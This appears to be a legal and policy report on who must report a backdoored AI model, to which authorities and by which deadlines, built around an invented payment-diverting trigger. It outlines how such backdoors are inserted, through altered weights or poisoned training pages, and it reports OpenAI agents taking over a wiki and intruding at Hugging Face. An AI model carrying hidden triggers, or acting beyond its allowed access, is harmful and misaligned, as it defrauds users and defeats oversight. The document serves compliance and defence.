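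A first report under the code must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The root cause and related patterns, such as near misses, can follow in a later report. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, made clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 73 doesn't list the contents of a report, but the Commission issued a separate template for high-risk systems with the draft guidance.

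The provider's recommendations could help firms with downloaded copies, since the provider can ask the authorities to publicise its warning. The code does not oblige the authorities to do so.

### What applies in December 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

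It is less clear when Article 73 applies. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the July 2026 amendment left that date unchanged. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. Article 73 is in a different chapter and the amendment doesn't postpone it, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

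In practice, Article 73's duty to report serious incidents has almost nothing to apply to yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, are not yet in force. The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system now in use falls into that group, except some that the Act treats separately, such as those for public authorities. The amendment's introduction lists Article 73 among the high-risk requirements that the Commission must carry over into machinery law by August 2028.

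The better reading is therefore that the duty to report under Article 73 starts when the high-risk rules take effect. Before the amendment became law, Pinsent Masons also listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties that lawmakers planned to delay. A cautious supplier can still report voluntarily before then.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft about eight weeks late and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. The draft has only a placeholder where it should describe an alert system between authorities. It is evidence of how the Commission read the law in 2025, but it is not binding.

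The amendment also changes who receives some incident reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office gains exclusive supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Providers of high-risk systems in this group will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Exceptions include many systems that financial institutions provide.

### A hidden trigger before any harm

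Suppose the provider in the invented case makes one of the most capable models and has signed the code. The researcher has demonstrated the trigger, but nobody knows of a diverted payment. The trigger is a malfunction under the draft guidance, because the model is not performing as intended. It is not yet a reportable serious incident, because the definition requires the malfunction to lead to harm.

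The code also covers near misses, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A blocked payment would qualify, but a dormant trigger fits less well because it may still cause harm. Hennis notes that near misses can oblige a provider to reassess its safety framework or update its report on the model. They do not start a deadline for notifying the AI Office.

A provider's duty to report a backdoor can depend on how the attacker inserted it. The code counts exfiltration of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, and its glossary defines exfiltration to include unauthorised access to weights in secure storage. If an intruder broke into the provider's storage and altered the weights, there is a good argument for reporting within five days, even if nobody has used the backdoor's trigger. The argument is imperfect because the code's test is whether the model's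 involvement led to the breach, and here the model was the target. If the attacker instead poisoned public web pages that the provider later used for training, the argument fails because nobody broke in.

Once money goes missing, the provider has to decide whether the loss is "serious harm to property". The draft guidance seems to be written for physical objects. Its factors include whether the property can still serve its purpose, and it suggests that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, which makes no sense for a bank transfer. Other factors are easier to apply, including the effect on people's livelihoods, whether the loss is permanent, and the scale of the harm. A loss that left a thousand workers without their wages would probably qualify, while a single €200 payment that the bank refunds would not.

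The provider could also treat the theft as a cyberattack and report it within five days instead of 15, which is the safer choice. The two-day limit for disruption of critical infrastructure is less likely to apply, because the disruption must be irreversible. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include the corruption of financial transaction records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. A bank can reconstruct its records from its customers' original payment instructions, but might not be able to if it has deleted them.

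### Hour 0 or hour 72

The code's clock starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. If nobody has suffered harm, neither the researcher's report at hour 0 nor the provider's confirmation at hour 72 starts the clock, which begins only when the provider also learns of a loss.

A reasonable suspicion is enough under the code, so if the researcher's report describes a real diverted payment, the provider would have a weak case for claiming that it had only an allegation until it finished its own tests. The researcher can attach a demonstration that the provider's staff could repeat in minutes, and once they had done so, they could hardly deny suspecting the model. However, the provider could fairly take some time to investigate a vague complaint about a wrong account number.

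| When the provider learns of a diverted payment and reasonably suspects the model | Limit for a serious cybersecurity breach | Limit for serious harm to property |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, from the researcher | Hour 120 | Hour 360 |
| Hour 72, during its own tests | Hour 192 | Hour 432 |
| Hour 108, from a bank | Hour 228 | Hour 468 |
| Not at all | None | None |

Even the earliest of these limits expires at the same hour the newspaper story is published. If a provider used all the time allowed, it would comply with the code, but the AI Office would learn of the backdoor from the press. The limits suit investigation better than warning, so a provider should send a short first report as soon as it confirms the trigger and note what it does not yet know, as the code permits.

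If 30 banks later discover diverted payments, the provider may cover these incidents in its reports on the first one if they are similar, provided it keeps to the original deadlines. It must keep sending updates until it has resolved the incident. The code treats an incident as resolved once the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. A provider might claim to have done this by withdrawing the files and publishing a warning, even though some of the 100 firms still run their downloaded copies.

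### Who reports when a firm has adapted the model

A firm with a derivative model has to report under Article 55 only if it has become a provider in its own right. For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing power as a guide. A firm becomes the provider of a modified model if its modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so few if any of the 40 firms with derivatives would have to report.

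The original provider's duty may extend to those derivatives. Under the code, "model" can include versions fine-tuned for different purposes, and the model's involvement in the harm can be indirect. A backdoor that survived fine-tuning came from the original model, so the original provider should report harm that a derivative causes. The provider could object that the term covers only versions it made itself, and the text is ambiguous on this point. It can also report only incidents it learns about, and it may not know that a derivative exists.

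Article 73 instead applies to the finished system. A firm that sells a high-risk system under its own name is the provider of that system, whoever made the model inside it. A firm also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. Processing payments is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the payment backdoor alone would not bring any of the 300 firms under Article 73. That would change if a firm also used the model to score loan applicants.

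| Company | Report under Article 55 | Report under Article 73, once the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | Yes, if the model is among the most capable and has led to a listed harm | Only for high-risk systems that it supplies itself |
| Firm that fine-tunes the model for payments | Normally no | No |
| Vendor that sells a loan-scoring product built on it | Normally no | Yes |
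| Bank that buys the loan-scoring product | No | Normally no, but must notify the vendor and the authorities |
| Bank that builds its own loan-scoring system on it | Normally no | Yes, but probably only for breaches of fundamental rights |

No one listed in this table would have to report a backdoor in a small open model used only for payments, because Article 55 would not cover the model and Article 73 would not cover the use. Any duty to report would have to come from other laws, such as DORA.

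### Duties to warn others in the chain

A report to an authority does not warn the firms that use the model. Several other duties in the Act could result in a warning to those firms, but most are in the postponed part of Chapter III.

Article 20 will require the provider of a high-risk system to act immediately if it has reason to believe that the system breaks the Act's rules. The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers (organisations that use the system in their work). This duty applies even if the system has caused no harm. For example, high-risk systems must resist attempts to manipulate their training data or models, so a vendor that finds a backdoor in its loan-scoring product would have to tell its customers even if nobody had used the trigger.

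Deployers, such as a bank using a vendor's loan-scoring system, also have to report problems to the vendor. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk, it will have to suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authority. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the vendor doesn't answer within 24 hours, the bank has to take over the vendor's reporting duties, so a bank with an unresponsive vendor should start preparing its own report on the first day.

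These rules connect the bank with the vendor, but the Act does not clearly oblige the vendor to notify the model's developer. The code only partly fills this gap. Its signatories must help users, downstream developers and others report serious incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels. They must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

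Information for downstream developers is the only part of the chain with rules already in force. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build the model into their systems. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the form on which signatories can record this information. A provider that knows of a backdoor could hardly call its documentation up to date if it left the backdoor out. But Article 53 does not set a deadline in hours or require the provider to send an alert, and most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they carry systemic risk.

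Two further rules, in Article 25, take effect with the rest of Chapter III. The original provider of a system must normally cooperate with a company that has modified it and become the new provider. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. The July 2026 amendment added fines for breaking either rule. A vendor negotiating such an agreement now could require the developer to report tampering within a fixed number of hours, much as a bank can in its contracts under DORA.

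Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such changes include software updates, edits to log files and overwriting training data. A provider that replaces a backdoored model at hour 72 should therefore keep an exact copy of the old weights and the logs. If it can't preserve this evidence, it can first send the authority a short notice, which should delay the replacement by a few minutes at most.

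### Why a bank may report only breaches of fundamental rights

A bank that builds its own loan-scoring system would be the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act and would also have to report under DORA. Article 73(9) of the AI Act avoids double reporting for the Act's listed sensitive uses. If another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

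The draft guidance treats DORA as equivalent for two of those uses: scoring applicants for credit, and pricing life and health insurance. This is because financial firms already report technology failures in detail on standard forms. Those forms are not designed to reveal discrimination, so firms must still report it under the AI Act. In one of the draft's examples, a model uses postcodes and systematically rejects loan applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

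Suppose a second trigger in the invented case lowers an applicant's credit score whenever the address contains a certain place name. A bank that built its own scoring system finds that the model has rejected 2,000 people from one district. If the effect is discriminatory, the bank must report it under Article 73, normally to its financial supervisor, which is also the market surveillance authority for such systems. If the trigger also caused a major incident under DORA, the bank must report that separately, within the much shorter deadlines for financial firms. If the trigger had only crashed the system, the bank would not have to report the crash under the AI Act as well.

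The exemption depends on who provides the system. A software vendor that sells the same scoring product to 50 banks is not normally a financial firm, so it does not report under DORA and would have to file a full report under Article 73. The draft is also carelessly worded, because it refers to AI systems that count as financial entities when it presumably means systems that financial entities provide.

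The two laws may be less equivalent than the draft assumes. DORA's thresholds concern the size of an incident and its effect on the firm and its services, whereas the AI Act's reporting duty depends on harm to individuals. Five families could lose their homes because of a faulty score without the incident meeting two of DORA's thresholds. The bank would then not have to report the incident under DORA, and the exemption would remove its duty to report the property damage under the AI Act. The final guidance could close this gap by limiting the exemption to incidents that the firm must report under the other law.

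### Disputes over the threshold

The most common criticism is that the exact reporting threshold is unclear. DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* had already raised the question of how authorities could assess seriousness uniformly, since the whole procedure depends on that assessment. A company may have to decide within two days whether an incident is serious, and national authorities could disagree about the same backdoor.

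In its draft guidance, the Commission argues for a high reporting threshold because authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that need no action. For the same reason, it interprets even the fundamental rights category narrowly, so that only significant interference with rights on a large scale would count, although the Act doesn't use the word "serious" there. A high threshold is sensible for ordinary errors, which AI systems make constantly, but a deliberate backdoor in a widely used model is rare and always calls for action. The Commission also lists early warning as the first purpose of reporting, and a warning is most valuable before anyone has triggered the backdoor.

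OpenAI's reporting in 2026 shows how much discretion companies have. Hennis describes a report to the Commission about OpenAI's agents taking over a dormant German wiki, an event that did not obviously cause any of the listed harms. The Commission confirmed receiving the report but did not say when it arrived or which provision it fell under. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the code sets no deadline for this kind of event. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the AI Office knew of another incident, "RubyGems", and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

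Hennis thinks companies can report doubtful cases more easily because the code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance may have helped with the wiki, but the RubyGems case suggests that it is not enough on its own. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report, and that governments want this to change. The Commission has begun to press companies, and by late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

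Another problem, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, is that the EU does not require an independent investigation after a report. This is a particular weakness for backdoors, because the provider may have poor security or a dishonest employee to hide and controls most of the evidence about how the tampering happened.

The simplest improvement would be to add deliberate tampering with a released model to the code's five-day category, even if no one has been harmed. The AI Office would receive few extra reports, because such discoveries are rare. If the limit ran from confirmation at hour 72, the report would be due by hour 192, three days after the newspaper story. To help the 300 firms, the code would also have to require the provider to warn users as soon as it confirms the tampering.

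## Other legal deadlines and a combined timetable

A compromised model can also trigger reporting duties under laws on product security, essential services, personal data and company disclosure. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws with software flaws, break-ins and data leaks in mind, so a firm often has to decide first whether a compromised model counts as any of the three.

### Product security, essential services and personal data in the EU

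Disclosing vulnerabilities was largely voluntary until the EU's Cyber Resilience Act made part of it compulsory (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). The Act covers connected hardware and software. Its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and the reporting platform opened the same day (cyberresilienceact.eu, *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting*, 2026).

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They must send each report simultaneously to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the vulnerability or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available for a vulnerability, and one month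 after the fuller notification for an incident.

Under the definition ComplexDiscovery quotes, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it, so a dormant trigger doesn't qualify. It might still be part of a severe incident, because that category includes incidents capable of damaging a product's ability to protect important data or functions. If an intruder broke into the provider's file store and altered the weights, the provider would struggle to justify waiting for a theft before reporting.

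The Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and what they can do. It sets no deadline in hours, but if the manufacturer doesn't inform them in good time, the CSIRT may do so itself. Of the EU rules that already apply, this one comes closest to requiring the warning that the 300 firms need.

It is unclear whether the rule applies to a model released on its own. The Act covers "products with digital elements", including software components that a company places on the market separately, and it defines software as consisting of computer code. Weights do nothing until other software loads and runs them, so a provider could argue that they are data. But the model works as a component of a larger program, and its files may contain code such as a chat template. Some high-risk AI systems also count as products under the Act, though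 a system includes more than a model. A model sold with the software that runs it is very probably a product. The case for weights alone is less clear, so a provider that wants to be safe should report.

The Act applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so some freely released open models will fall outside it. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) also lists open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source software without being its manufacturer, among those with a duty to report. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says stewards will use the platform "once applicable", probably because most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027.

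The rules are clearer for a software vendor. If its invoicing program contains the model, the program is a product, and the vendor must report an exploited backdoor in it even though the backdoor came from someone else's component. A model that customers reach only through the provider's servers is normally a service, so a different law may apply.

That law is NIS2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of essential and important organisations, such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers. When these organisations have a significant incident, they must send a CSIRT or another national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. Under detailed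 EU rules for cloud services, an incident is also significant if malicious action compromises the integrity of customers' data, which describes an altered payment well. The provider's online model may count as a cloud service. Banks report under DORA instead, but a hospital among the 300 firms could have its own NIS2 deadlines.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies if the trigger alters personal data. Its definition of a personal data breach includes unlawful alteration as well as leaks, so replacing an employee's account number in a payroll file qualifies. Because the bank decides how the data are used, it must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the bank must also tell the people concerned without undue delay. A provider that processes the data on the bank's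 behalf must tell the bank without undue delay. If every altered payment was to a company, the bank may have nothing to report under the GDPR.

### Rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

US banks must tell their federal regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). The 36 hours start when the bank determines that the incident has materially disrupted or degraded its operations, or is reasonably likely to. An incident in which a thief diverts a few payments may never meet that threshold. The same rule requires companies that provide certain services to banks to alert affected customers as soon as possible, but only about incidents likely to materially disrupt or degrade those services for at least four hours. This wording is a poor fit for a backdoored model that still answers every request on time.

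Companies with shares listed in the United States must disclose a material cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so a large bank could lose a lot of money to the backdoor without having to disclose it.

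California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The payment backdoor therefore does not have to be reported under SB 53, but a backdoor that changed doses in a hospital's prescriptions could require a report if it injured patients.

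New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law but allows 72 hours for reporting instead of 15 days. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The broadest US duty is also still pending. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical sectors to report to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a qualifying incident has occurred. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, more than a year past its legal deadline. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

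CIRCIA may add to the overlap between federal rules. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* reports that a panel held by Congress's audit office heard that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to existing ones, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Outsiders can't yet judge how well the rules fit together, because the government has not published the final text, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

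In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, published final rules on incident reporting on 18 March 2026, and these apply from 18 March 2027. The FCA noted in *PS26/2* (2026) that many of the incidents it hears about begin at third parties. Firms will report in phases once an incident meets set thresholds, and TLT's *New operational incident reporting rules for banks and CRR firms* lists cyber-attacks and third-party failures among the incidents covered. A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting* adds that firms will also have to keep a register of their material third-party arrangements and submit it every year. A model downloaded without a contract could easily be missing from this register, as it could from DORA's. Until March 2027, UK firms remain under their general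 duty to tell regulators promptly about anything the regulators would expect to know.

### The deadlines for one backdoor

The table uses the original version of the invented case. The provider confirms the trigger at hour 72 and warns its online customers at hour 96. The newspaper story appears at hour 120. The bank using the online service finds its first altered payment at hour 108 and tells the provider at once. The bank with a downloaded copy finds one at hour 132. Both payments were to private individuals. Nobody yet knows how the attacker got in.

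The US rows cover banks subject to US rules that are in the same two positions, assuming each bank makes the necessary decision when it classifies the incident under DORA, at hours 110 and 134. Where the table gives two times for one duty, they are for the initial report and the follow-up, in that order, unless otherwise stated.

| Duty and recipient | Provider | Bank using the online service | Bank with a downloaded copy |
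|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, to the financial supervisor | None | 114 and 186 | 138 and 210 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, to a CSIRT and ENISA | 132 and 180, if the model is a product | None | None |
| NIS2, to a CSIRT or national authority | 132 and 180, if NIS2 covers the service | None, because DORA applies | None, because DORA applies |
| GDPR, to the data protection authority | None, but must tell the bank without undue delay | 180 | 204 |
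| AI Act and its code, to the AI Office | 228 as a cybersecurity breach, or 468 as harm to property | None | None |
| US 36-hour rule, to the bank's regulator | None | 146, if serious enough | 170, if serious enough |
| SEC filing, to the public | Only if listed and the incident is material to it | 206, or 254 with a weekend, if material | 230, or 278 with a weekend, if material |
| California's SB 53 | None without death or injury | None | None |

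The SEC figures count each business day as 24 hours. RAISE, CIRCIA and the new UK rules would add rows to the timetable in 2027 if they take effect as planned. However, the payment backdoor would probably not meet New York's definition either.

The first report is due from a bank, although the provider has known about the backdoor longest. Authorities may hear of the problem at hour 114 from this customer, which can describe its losses but not their cause. The provider's first deadline comes 12 hours after the newspaper story. If the provider had found at hour 72 that an intruder had altered its files, its first reports under the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 would probably have been due at hour 96. The earliest deadline therefore depends on how the attacker got in, which may take weeks to establish.

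The provider's deadlines also depend on the first bank's decision to tell it about the altered payment, which none of the reporting duties in the table requires. If the bank had told only its supervisor, the provider might have kept believing that nobody had used the trigger, and its deadlines would not have started to run. A provider's first warning should therefore ask customers to report losses, and their contracts should require them to do so.

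### When a firm becomes aware

Most of these deadlines start when a firm becomes "aware", but the word means different things under different laws. Under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board's guidelines treat a firm as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer is aware once it knows of reliable evidence of exploitation. Under the AI Act's code, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough. Under the two US rules that already apply to banks and listed companies, the deadline starts only once the firm has determined how serious the incident is.

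A shorter reporting period can therefore end later than a longer one. Suppose the first bank finds the altered payment at hour 108 but decides only at hour 150 that the incident is likely to degrade its operations materially. Its GDPR report is due at hour 180, after 72 hours, and its US report is due at hour 186, after 36 hours.

If a deadline runs from a firm's decision, the firm can gain time by deciding slowly, so the SEC also forbids unreasonable delay in deciding. A deadline that runs from awareness puts more pressure on firms with good monitoring, because they notice problems sooner and have to report them before they understand them. CIRCIA's "reasonable belief" is a sensible compromise, but firms will still disagree about when a belief becomes reasonable.

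A single log can help a firm defend its timing under all these laws. It should record when the firm received the warning, when it first suspected that its own copy was compromised, when it confirmed an altered payment, and when it decided whether the incident was serious, with the evidence for each. Without the log, staff may tell one authority that something happened at hour 96 and tell another that what looks like the same event happened at hour 108. Both answers could be correct, but the firm will have to explain the difference.

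### Many firms on the same clock

Ordinary incidents reach authorities at different times, but a warning about a shared model starts the reporting period at many firms in the same minute. If 40 of the 60 EU financial firms use the online service, the latest possible deadline for their first DORA notification is hour 120 for all 40. The other 20 learn of the backdoor from the newspaper, and their latest possible deadline is hour 144. If every firm files all three DORA reports and one GDPR notification, authorities will receive 240 reports about one backdoor, not counting updates, NIS2 reports or anything from outside the EU.

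The firms will also ask the provider the same questions. If each of its 200 online customers wants a half-hour call, the calls will take 100 hours of staff time. Ten people working without a break could finish them in ten hours, so the last customer would get its answers at hour 106, four hours before the first bank must complete its classification under the timetable above. Those ten people may include engineers trying to build a replacement. The provider could avoid many of these calls by sending the shared description of the cause, suggested earlier for DORA reports, with its warning and publishing answers to new questions for everybody.

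Like financial supervisors, CISA has difficulty linking reports, and it revised its voluntary reporting form in November 2026. According to Mascellino, the form now uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard framework, to describe attackers' behaviour, so that the agency can more easily connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. This shared vocabulary will help less with a backdoor if the reports don't also name the model. A firm whose model is a renamed derivative should give the model's current name and, if known, the name of its parent.

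Simultaneous deadlines also affect the order of disclosure. A provider that finishes its own checks first may not warn customers until late on a Friday, leaving their compliance teams to work through the weekend. Waiting until Monday would be worse, because the model would keep processing payments in the meantime. The provider can ease the problem by warning firms as soon as it has confirmed the trigger and sending the details for their reports a few hours later, though a bank's reporting period may start with the first message.

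### Reporting during an embargo

An embargo is an agreement between private parties and does not suspend any of these duties. Each report therefore reaches people the finder and the provider did not choose. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the CSIRT that first receives a report normally passes it without delay to the CSIRTs of the other member states where the manufacturer has made the product available. If 27 national teams and ENISA all held the finding for 14 days, the leak rate assumed earlier would give an 18% chance of at least one leak.

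Intruders can also steal information from authorities. Pape reports that US bank regulators have said, in an unenforceable memo, that they will tell banks within 72 hours about breaches of the regulators' own data. A bank that has included the trigger in its report needs to know much sooner, because a thief would want the trigger.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the CSIRT that first receives a report may, in exceptional circumstances, delay sharing it with the others on justified cybersecurity grounds. The Act gives an ongoing coordinated disclosure as one example, and the manufacturer can request the delay. The European Commission adopted more detailed rules for these delays on 11 December 2025. A delay may last only as long as strictly necessary, and the CSIRT must tell ENISA its reasons and when it expects to share the report. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA may at first receive only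 a general description.

This rule protects the embargo, but the manufacturer still has to file on time. It makes most sense for a software flaw that takes weeks to repair. For the payment backdoor, a delay could do more harm than good, because the CSIRTs left out are among the few bodies that could warn firms with downloaded copies in their own countries. If the terms of the delay allow a partial release, the first CSIRT could instead identify the model and its compromised versions immediately and withhold the trigger.

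An SEC filing is a harder case because it is public. The Attorney General can postpone it if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, but that would be hard to show for a payment fraud. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, so it does not have to publish the trigger. But once one listed bank decides that its losses are material, it must file within four business days, so the embargo can last no longer than that.

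Messages to customers would probably end the secrecy sooner. From hour 110, DORA requires the first bank to tell clients without undue delay about a major incident affecting their money, and the GDPR may require it to write to the people whose details changed. The matter cannot stay secret once forty banks are sending such letters, so an embargo on a compromised model can last only until firms start finding losses. The parties should write an exception for legal reports into the agreement and keep the trigger out of those reports unless an authority needs it.

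### One entry point for EU reports

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that firms file each EU incident report once, through a single online entry point run by ENISA, which would pass it to the authorities entitled to it. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, and was separate from the AI amendments already in force. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the laws affected as NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act and two laws on critical organisations and electronic identification.

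The main evidence for the plan comes from a study cited in a presentation in the files of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. Of the organisations surveyed, 82% had to notify more than one authority of a cybersecurity incident, and 21% had to notify five. Industry associations argue that this work takes security staff away from the incident itself. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from a Czech member of that campaign, asks for "one incident, one report". Denmark supported an EU portal because a single national platform had served it well, according to the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, but found no support among the other states.

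Pisonero Hernández reports in *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* that several of those states objected that the system would be complex and could endanger national security and the security of information systems. The security objection is serious for a compromised model. A central portal could hold reports from banks, hospitals and energy companies showing which of them still run the model, and an intruder would learn more there than from any single authority. CENTR, an association of national internet domain registries, doubts that many firms would benefit, since an EU company usually files these reports in one member state wherever it does business. That weakens the case for an EU portal, but a firm may still have to notify several authorities within that state.

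A portal also leaves most of the legal differences in place. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that NIS2's triggers, contents and time limits would not change. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, therefore also wants one template and aligned timelines, with the AI Act included. The omnibus would, however, extend the GDPR's limit from 72 hours to 96 and require notification only of high-risk breaches. The longer limit would move the first bank's GDPR deadline from hour 180 to hour 204, which is no closer to its DORA deadlines.

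The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) that the Council rejected the single EU portal in favour of a national entry point in each member state, with an EU-level information point. The Council also wants provisions towards a harmonised framework and for cross-border notifications, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Talks can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). None of this is law, so firms must keep using the existing channels.

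National entry points would give the two banks in the example much of the saving in paperwork if each bank could file its DORA and GDPR reports in one place. They would be less useful for discovering that 60 firms in several countries had the same compromised model. An EU portal could search all the reports for a model name or file hash on the day they arrived, but national systems could do so only if they exchanged reports quickly in a common format. The Council's plan could allow such searches without a central store if every national form had a field for the AI model involved and the states agreed to share that field immediately.

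## Exercise injects that test the timing and order of disclosure

Firms can use an exercise to find out, before a real case, whether their staff would meet these deadlines. Staff respond to an invented emergency while observers record who told whom, and when. Unlike a real compromise, an exercise can also be repeated with other firms, with the same events in a different order, to measure how much the order matters.

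### How an exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, an organiser describes events and the players say what they would do. This is cheap and shows whether people know the plan and agree on who makes each decision, but not whether the emergency number on a contact list still works or how long a bank needs to fill in an incident report. In a live-play exercise, the players make the calls, write the notices and complete the forms, usually on test copies of their systems. Live play costs more, and a stray message could alarm people outside the exercise, so organisers label every message as an exercise.

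Both kinds of exercise rely on injects, which are pieces of information, such as a customer's complaint or a call from a reporter, that organisers give players at set moments to prompt decisions. Organisers keep a master list of when each inject arrives, who receives it, what it contains and how the players should respond. Controllers deliver the injects, and evaluators record what the players do and when.

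Players do not always do what the next inject assumes. If no bank tells the provider about a stolen payment, for example, the provider has nothing to react to. The master list therefore needs reserve injects, such as a customer's complaint directly to the provider.

In many tabletop exercises, everyone sits in one room while a facilitator reads each event aloud. That format cannot test the order of disclosure because every team hears everything at once. The teams need separate rooms or calls, and each should receive only the messages addressed to it.

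### What past exercises tested

CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents in 2024. The first, in June, lasted four hours and brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft site in Virginia, according to CISA. They practised sharing information about an attack involving an "AI-enabled system". CyberScoop (2024) lists OpenAI, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the other companies, and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand as observers. CISA used the second exercise, set in the financial sector, to test a draft of its AI playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. It wanted to see how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident and where their information-sharing plans fall short. CISA has posted only the first scenario, and its account of the series gives no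 response times.

British financial firms and authorities run market-wide exercises called SIMEX. Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019) describes the one in November 2018, in which 29 leading firms and market operators faced a severe cyber attack and a long outage at a globally important bank. One aim was to test whether the sector's response framework let firms coordinate. The Bank of England published the exercise's main findings almost eleven months later. According to Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019), the sector had carried out the recommendations of the previous exercise but still had room to improve. Participants also practised using the executive group through which the authorities deal with firms in a crisis. The Bank of England reported that UK Finance, an industry association, had promised to support the framework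 to improve firms' technical response.

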